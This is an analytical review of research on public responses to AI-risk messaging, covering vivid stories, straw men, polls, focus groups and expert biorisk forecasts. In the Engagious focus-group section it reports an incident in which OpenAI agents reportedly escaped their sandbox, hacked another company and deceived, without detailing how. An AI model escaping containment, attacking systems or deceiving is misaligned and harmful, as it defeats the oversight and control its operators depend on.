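Critics face a similar problem. Pointing out a story's weak steps should help if people overrate it because its details fit together well, but it may achieve little or even backfire if fear has stopped them from considering probability. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a low-probability risk raised people's concern even when most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance. He suggests that officials who want to calm people may do better to change the subject. Clarke would dislike that advice, since he regards panic as very rare and thinks officials use the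 idea of it to justify withholding information.

A single measurement can't distinguish between these accounts, because a story could raise fear while lowering the judged probability of misuse. Experimenters would need to ask people separately how likely the story is, how likely misuse of any kind is, how worried they are and what they want governments to do.

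## Experiments on vivid stories, AI warnings and straw men

Few experimenters have asked the same people all four of those questions. Researchers who study AI warnings have mostly measured worry or general opinion, while most experiments on straw men have used topics unrelated to AI.

Older experiments outside AI suggest what to expect. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they tended to predict a win for the man they had imagined. Imagining can also have the opposite effect. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A supervirus story could therefore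 raise or lower readers' estimates of the risk, because most people can picture an angry boy at a laptop but hardly anyone can picture what he would do next.

Stories don't clearly persuade better than statistics. Zebregs and colleagues pooled 15 studies of health messages in 2015 and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what people intended to do. People give more help to one identified victim than to a group described by statistics, but the average difference is tiny. The correlation was 0.05 in Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis.

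Frightening messages have a more reliable effect. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people, and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the frightening message would score higher than one who hadn't about 58% of the time. But fear appeals usually promote an action, such as giving up smoking, and they work better when they include a statement that people can do it. Someone who reads about a supervirus can do very little except support a policy, so the average may not apply to warnings of that kind.

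### One victim or many

Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, came closest to testing a misuse story. They wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

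Concern rose whichever story people read, but it ended up 0.06 points higher among those who read about a single victim than among those who read the statistical version (b = −.06, p = .016; the coefficient is negative because the researchers gave the statistical version the higher code). The p-value implies a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than a campaigner might hope from the advice in the title.

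Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06-point effect. The researchers say vividness fully explains the effect because the remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant. That claim is too strong, because the uncertainty range for the remainder includes the whole effect. They also didn't vary vividness separately from the kind of victim, so participants may have rated a story as vivid because it worried them.

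One figure caption in their post describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, which is the reverse of the result in the text. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the coefficients fit the text unless vividness made people less concerned, and the caption also numbers the two versions differently from the analysis.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was hypothetical, whereas the others came from news reports, so a misuse story apparently doesn't have to be real to worry readers. The reason this story did best is less clear, because a nerve agent is also more frightening than a deepfake, and the researchers didn't write a far-fetched version for comparison. Smith's essay on the supervirus also differs from this story in that it describes an individual attacker and treats the victims as a mass.

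Ward and colleagues take no position on whether more concern is a good thing. They note that vividness can go too far, and think the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so with nuclear power.

### What one reading session changes

In one American experiment, a single-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" barely changed opinion. Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

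Reading a whole article has a larger effect. In May 2024 researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version said AI would bring better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but warned of errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance. A control group read only a definition of AI. The table gives the differences from the control group on seven-point scales.

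| Opinion | After the hopeful article | After the alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

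The alarming article moved opinion at least twice as far as the hopeful one, but its effect on support for regulation was about a quarter of its effect on beliefs about AI's impact. The effect on support for regulation matters more to someone who wants a law passed. The effect on beliefs is also slightly suspect, because the survey asked about the same topics the articles had just covered. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no similar test for the control group, so the groups may have differed in patience.

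Neither article was about mass death. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered that subject, although it mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. In the study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half the versions used phrases such as "how they think", and half used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them" instead. A further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

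The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. However, a German experiment with 862 people found that machine-like wording increased trust in AI. The question is therefore unsettled, but a few loaded verbs probably have at most a modest effect.

The Doomsday packet changed some opinions. People became more negative about AI's overall effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the evidence as Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the factor was about 37. These factors measure how strong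 the evidence is that opinions changed, but not how much they changed.

The result for safety testing is less reliable than its factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about society doesn't have this problem because it was the same both times. But the researchers compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, when they could also have compared them with the four groups who had read neutral packets.

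The evidence was inconclusive on whether reading the packet's pages of catastrophic warnings made people more worried about humans losing control of AI. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. They did seem to write about AI in slightly more human terms afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call a similar figure weak within a paragraph or two.

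Experts' views may be harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts: an excerpt on AI's dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the engineer Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the magazine article did. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

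This is weak evidence that vividness fails with experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a simple comparison of two texts would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, almost three times the average effect of a fear appeal. About 90% of the people Field emailed never replied. The magazine article was an odd baseline for a debate about misuse, because it was about a technique for blocking malicious use of AI. The other texts dealt mostly with different dangers, so the experiment doesn't show how experts react to a story about a bioterrorist. One participant, asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is close to what the virologist Angela Rasmussen said about biosecurity scenarios.

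### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Critics of far-fetched scenarios often also argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some people saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

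The researchers then asked participants how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how people who saw the catastrophe headlines differed from the control group. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

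| Question | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
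| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe, and in most rows they also slightly raised concern about present harms. The only row that supports the critics comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That is the largest number in the table, and it narrowly misses statistical significance after adjustment.

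The third experiment contradicts the second. Its reported p-value implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the same question, which leaves little room for a distraction effect. The difference between the two results is also larger than chance would easily explain. The experiments differed in two ways that might matter. Half the people in the second were British, and each person in it rated only one statement of each kind, while people in the third rated them all. Someone who rates mass unemployment and human extinction side by side may answer differently from someone who sees only one. The article's title is therefore a little too firm. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

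People in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. They may have rated everything near the top of the scale, or they may not have believed in the catastrophe enough to think about its size. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who argues that larger harms deserve more weight, because that argument works only on people who treat ten million deaths as vastly worse than a thousand.

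These headlines described AI slipping out of human control, which is closer to Jacob Coxon's warning than to Smith's. A story about a terrorist might have a different effect because, like present harms such as deepfakes, it involves a human culprit. The experiments also measured individual opinion, whereas critics often have money and political attention in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes this point. It takes the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. A minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between problems, whereas a survey respondent doesn't.

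### When a straw man persuades

Experiments on straw men have mostly used politics, everyday disputes or charity. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarises the best-known early experiment, which Bizer, Kozak and Holterman published in 2009. They asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office, one of whom used a straw man in some versions but not in others. Some participants believed the election was in their own state, and others believed it was far away.

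Across the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate when the election was in a distant state but had no effect when the election was nearby. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man persuades people who aren't reading carefully. Someone who scrolls past a joke about teenagers and superviruses is probably like the participants who read about a distant election, but a biosecurity official who reads the same joke is not.

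The wording matters as well. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, ran three experiments in French and found that people accept a straw man more readily when:

- it distorts the opponent's argument and not the conclusion;
- it places two arguments side by side, without the word *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the speaker is reporting someone else's view;
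- it echoes what the opponent explicitly said and not what the opponent implied.

A critic who mocks the supervirus story almost always meets the first and third conditions, because the story is an argument for the risk claim and Smith spelled it out in detail. Writing "since you think anyone with a laptop can end civilisation" would instead distort the conclusion, and the "since" would prompt readers to check whether anybody thinks so. If the French results apply here, readers will accept a distortion of the story more readily than a distortion of the risk claim.

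However, people are generally not easily fooled by straw men. Schumann (2022) reports in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* that participants in her earlier experiments with colleagues consistently agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with those who argued fairly.

Younis measured more directly how much a straw man harms the critic who uses it. In each of three experiments, 200 people read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or ignored them, then gave an argument for the other charity that was the same in every version. Each experiment measured a different outcome on seven-point scales.

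Misrepresenting A made B seem less trustworthy, by 0.39 points compared with restating A accurately and 0.35 compared with ignoring A. It also made B seem less reasonable, by 0.74 and 0.67 points respectively. But it had no clear effect on how persuasive people found B or on which charity they chose. Participants seem to have disapproved of B's conduct while judging B's own argument on its merits.

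Speaker B did no better by restating A's argument accurately than by ignoring it, but this was not a strong test of whether steelmanning wins arguments. In a preliminary check, people rated the accurate restatements only 4.9 out of 7 for accuracy on average, so many readers may not have thought them especially fair. Speaker B also never answered the points after restating them. Younis notes that in earlier persuasion research, messages that raise opposing arguments and refute them gain credibility, while those that only mention them do not.

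Speaker B always had a real argument as well, whereas a critic who offers only mockery gives the audience nothing else to judge. The topic was also chosen because people will change their minds about it, but many people who read about AI doom have already picked a side. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, had participants judge political straw men that either suited or conflicted with their ideology, and then interviewed them. Their data suggest that how people rate such an argument is separate from whether they can identify the fallacy. A reader could therefore recognise that a critic has caricatured Smith and still enjoy the caricature.

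People who give warnings can lose support by overstating their case. *Argument-stretching* reports three experiments about politicians who push an argument slightly too far, and finds a wider penalty than Younis did. People formed a bad impression of the stretched argument and then became less willing to support both the politician and the policy. If this applies to AI, moving from "AI may help trained attackers" to "every dumb angry teenager" could reduce both votes for biosecurity and respect for the speaker. That would partly cancel the concern gained by telling a vivid story, but no experiment has compared the two effects.

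### A silly story and a mocking reply

None of these experimenters showed people a far-fetched misuse story and then a critic ridiculing it, although that is how much of the public came across the subject in 2026. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group would read about a teenager who makes a supervirus, and a second group of the same size would read about a trained team that attempts the same thing. The two stories would be equally long and vivid, with no technical detail. Half of each group would then read a short reply that ridicules the story. A control group would read an unrelated article.

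Specialists should check beforehand that one story is more plausible than the other. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) offer a model for this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Before giving 24 scenarios to 960 Americans, they asked eight experts which kind of AI failure each scenario illustrated, and reclassified two where the experts disagreed with their classification. The scenarios drew on reported incidents and included malicious use, but the researchers had no reason to write an absurd one because they wanted to learn which failures people recognise.

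The experiment would need to be large because it would test whether ridicule does more damage to the teenager story than to the other. This is a difference between two differences, which is harder to measure than a simple effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four main groups, or about 3,100 in all. For 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 12,500. The smaller total is about the size of one of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, and the larger is slightly more than all three combined.

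The researchers should also contact everyone again a month later. Every AI experiment described here measured opinion within minutes of the reading, when a story is most vivid. A joke's effect may fade faster than the fear it responded to, or people may remember the joke and forget the warning.

Accuracy is the hardest outcome to measure, because nobody knows the true probability of catastrophic misuse, and greater concern is an improvement only if people were too calm before. But researchers could check some beliefs by asking readers what the first writer claimed, whether the critic gave any reason to doubt attacks by trained groups, and how likely misuse is by a teenager and by anyone at all. Readers who rate misuse by a teenager as more likely than misuse by anyone commit the conjunction fallacy.

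The most informative answers would come from people who read the teenager story and were then asked about trained groups. If the mockery also lowers their estimate of the risk from trained groups, the weak-man argument has worked. If it lowers only their estimate of the risk from teenagers, readers are separating the example from the claim on their own, and critics who laugh at the example are doing less harm than the people giving the warnings fear they do.

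## Polls, message tests and focus groups

Unlike experiments, polls can't isolate the effect of one story, but they can show what people already fear when a warning reaches them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

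These answers don't show what people imagine going wrong. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He was most worried about losing his job and could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He didn't need an expert to picture this scenario, which is as specific as Smith's supervirus.

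Large majorities also take extinction seriously when pollsters raise it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the public as seeing a "moderate risk", which sounds like a different belief. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned and call it a real possibility.

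### People using AI, or AI on its own

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose the agents, although Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence had dominated the news that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because people can worry about both dangers but more about one.

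Some of the 52% who told Quinnipiac that human misuse is the greater worry may have had scams in mind rather than bioterrorism. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a study of 16 concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly highest. People use AI for all three, so a respondent who feared any of them could truthfully choose human misuse. Clearer Thinking collected the data for that study in October 2025, almost a year before the Quinnipiac poll, but nothing suggests that Americans have since stopped worrying about fraud. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), people who explained in their own words why AI is unsafe mainly mentioned inaccurate information.

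Two other polls come closer to measuring concern about catastrophic AI misuse, but neither measures it directly. MacKenzie, in *Poll*, reports a Morning Consult survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 76% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors will use AI to harm the United States. The question didn't specify the harm, which could be anything from propaganda to an epidemic. The Daily Signal's *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* describes another advocacy group's survey, of 800 voters, in which bioterrorism worried people more than Russia or China did. That survey measured fear of biological attack in general, not how much people think AI adds to the danger.

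The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) did mention biology. It asked about letting government experts test AI models before release, to see whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". Someone might support the tests because of any item on that list, or because testing sounds sensible. The list may itself raise support by unpacking the danger into specific examples.

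A separate figure for public fear of AI-assisted biological attack is therefore hard to find, although AI executives mention this scenario more than any other. A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by asking people how likely they think it is that somebody will use AI to start an epidemic, and then how likely it is that a lone amateur, a trained group or a government will. The answers would show whether people picture Smith's teenager at all.

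### What the answer options do

The answer choices affect poll results even on simpler questions. When AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI, nearly everyone chose one of its three answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also let people say they weren't sure. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, while Gallup (2026) let people answer that it does equal amounts of each.

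| Poll | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive or "too slow" answer | No opinion or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not offered |
| Speed: Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Harm or good: Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 53% | Not offered | 34% | 13% |
| Harm or good: Gallup, 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | Not reported |

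The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in the first two rows, so letting people say they are unsure seems to make little difference. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. On a similar question about three weeks later, the figure ranged from 59% among independents to 71% among Democrats. We can therefore say fairly safely that roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

The claim that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good has much weaker support. It is true in Quinnipiac's poll but false in Gallup's, which offered a middle option. That option seems to have attracted optimists more than pessimists. Among people who took a side, about 61% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose harm, compared with about 81% of Gallup's. Someone could cite Gallup to show that few people are firmly pessimistic, or that hardly anyone is firmly optimistic. Quinnipiac asked only about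 daily life, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference between the polls.

Mentioning a drawback can change opinion too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Respondents were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over other countries. Safety standards and a slowdown aren't the same policy, but a campaigner who quotes only the 86% leaves out the objection that divides people most, which is the risk of falling behind.

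The level of concern a poll finds also depends on how it raises the subject. In a Fox News poll, 66% of registered voters said they were concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People may worry about AI when a pollster mentions it but seldom think about it otherwise.

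### Experts and the public

Experts appear to worry more than the public about AI-enabled weapons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel placed weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe of 24 risks for the next five years. The other four were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, centralisation of power and false information.

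Two of those five resemble concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, where the public ranked misinformation and authoritarian control near the top but did not put weapons in its top three. Seismic's five-country survey suggests a wider gap, because respondents expected AI's greatest benefits to be in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. They may well have been thinking of faster vaccines, and people can expect those while still fearing an engineered epidemic, but few respondents are likely to have had Smith's scenario in mind.

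The gap can't be measured from these surveys. The experts rated how severe each harm would be, while Clearer Thinking measured worry. The experts' category also combined bioweapons with malware and autonomous weapons, and a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An expert could therefore have rated the category highly because of an expensive cyberattack that killed no one. The experts also specialised in AI, whereas many of the objections to the supervirus come from biologists. To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask AI experts, biologists and the public the same question about biological attack.

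### Jobs, children and weapons

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would move people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers say they hope to "mobilize at least some groups of the public to demand action", so the study is campaign research as well as social science.

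They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. People picked the one that would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown.

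If people saw a message 1,000 times and chose it as most motivating 350 times and least motivating 150 times, it would score +0.20. If they chose it as most and least motivating equally often, it would score zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did very well and performed the most consistently. Those about weapons of mass destruction drew what the researchers call "modest engagement", mostly from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last.

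With this scoring, every choice of "most" comes with a choice of "least", so the pluses and minuses cancel out across the 18 messages, and some must score below zero even if people find all of them persuasive. The results show that existential risk motivated people less than jobs did, but not whether it would motivate them if it were the only message they heard.

Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times, so chance is a small problem. A bigger problem is that three sentences represented each theme. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health score, and without it the theme averaged zero. Different sentences might also have changed the ranking of existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

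Messages about weapons, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues obscure this difference in their conclusion, where they dismiss campaigns about "existential or catastrophic" risks together. Their data are much weaker evidence against leading with misuse than against leading with extinction, although the weapons messages clearly did worse than those about jobs.

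The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, grasp exponential growth poorly and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They admit they haven't tested these explanations on AI. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a difficult case for these explanations, because it moved the public with a story about nuclear war. The researchers answer that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. If familiarity works this way, warnings about a deliberate epidemic should work better than warnings about an AI takeover, because almost everyone remembers COVID. The message test can't confirm this, since its theme was weapons in general.

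It also measured what people said would make them act, which may differ from what actually makes them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to fewer petitions than its score suggests.

### The Hugging Face incident in a focus group

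Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting as they listen.

In July, Engagious used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue in the script that people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious summarized the incident as an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacking others and engaging in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the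 incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

The dial tests are weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Different people took part in each round, and they weren't randomly assigned to a script. August's groups might have been easier to persuade from the start, or news in the two or three weeks between rounds might have made everyone more anxious. It is still plausible that a real event persuades people better than an executive's opinion, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

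The script also changed in other ways. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. That admission could have made sceptics more receptive even without the Hugging Face incident. It may also explain why August's participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. To isolate the incident's effect, Engagious would have needed to assign people at random to two scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

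The incident involved an AI acting on its own, whereas the "future problems" in the script began with humans using AI to cause catastrophic harm. A model that can break into real computer systems makes AI-assisted hacking more believable, but it is poor evidence about bioterrorism, because escaping a sandbox doesn't show that an agent could help anyone in a laboratory. Since the script presented the dangers together, listeners may have accepted a claim about misuse because of evidence about an AI acting on its own.

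Participants in the July round also supported six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners may not need a catastrophic example to win support for those policies.

Engagious also tested a script by "techno-optimists". Participants disliked it, and its claims about health, food and the economy struck them as miraculous. Engagious concluded that the script contained many weak arguments. This result is about one script, and unless that script made the optimists' best case, the test may only have shown that people reject a weak man.

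### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can change the views of an audience that is already worried. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed surveys both before and after the event.

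The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose among seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if the ranges are represented by their midpoints, as Kestin and Soares do. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

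| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Nine of the 15 newcomers (60%) moved up. Even if the 15 were a random sample of newcomers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. None of the ten experts moved up, but there would be about an 8% chance of that even if each had been as likely to move up as the people in the row above. "Expert" is also a generous label, because the survey asked how much people had heard or read of the arguments, not whether they had worked on AI.

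The pattern still makes sense. People who already know an argument, whether it is right or wrong, have less to learn from hearing it again than newcomers do. Newcomers are also less likely to know the best replies. The survey doesn't show whether a newcomer learned something true or didn't know how to answer a false claim.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study. His argument was about superintelligence, so the study didn't measure how people respond to warnings about misuse.

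Confidence rose along with the estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a skilful speaker with a bad argument could produce the same result.

### Is a persuasive message a fair one?

These tests show which messages people accept, but people also accept false and misleading messages, and none of the tests measured fairness. A campaigner could test 50 stories and keep the one that changes opinion most, without considering whether events are likely to unfold that way.

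Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They explain that, because of availability, a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then advise campaigners to use availability, and call vivid stories of present harm relevant "regardless of how common they may be". The deaths are real and deserve attention for their own sake, but a speaker who relies on listeners overestimating how often something happens should tell them how often it does happen.

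Their larger plan is to win public support by talking about jobs and children, then use that support to get safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is fair if the rules would help with the harms the campaign talks about. Safety tests, for example, could protect children as well as catch a model that helps terrorists. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots hasn't agreed to limits on biological research, and no one should count that signature as support for them.

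Engagious's change looks like an improvement by the same standard. Conservatives had some reason to discount warnings from executives with money at stake, and an actual event is better evidence than an executive's word. The script would have been fairer still if it had told listeners that the Hugging Face incident showed what an AI might do on its own, but not how much AI would help a bioterrorist.

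After measuring how far a message moves people, testers could check its fairness by telling the same people how typical the example is, giving them the best objection to it and asking again. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on what the message left out. Kestin did some of this at Harvard by putting objections to Soares, but he asked for people's estimates only before and after the whole event, so the effect of the objections can't be separated from that of the rest of the event.

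## What experts forecast, and how the question shapes the answer

Researchers can define an event exactly and ask many informed people how likely it is, instead of arguing from one story. The people they ask don't have to agree on how the event would happen. The largest exercise of this kind on AI and biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of them with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

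The question was how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It includes no attacker or motive that readers could ridicule. But it probably covers more than misuse. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a follow-up survey by the same institute and explain that "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

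Both surveys also included questions about how the answer would change under various conditions. The follow-up covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000 people.

| Survey | Condition | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, experts | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
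| | The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
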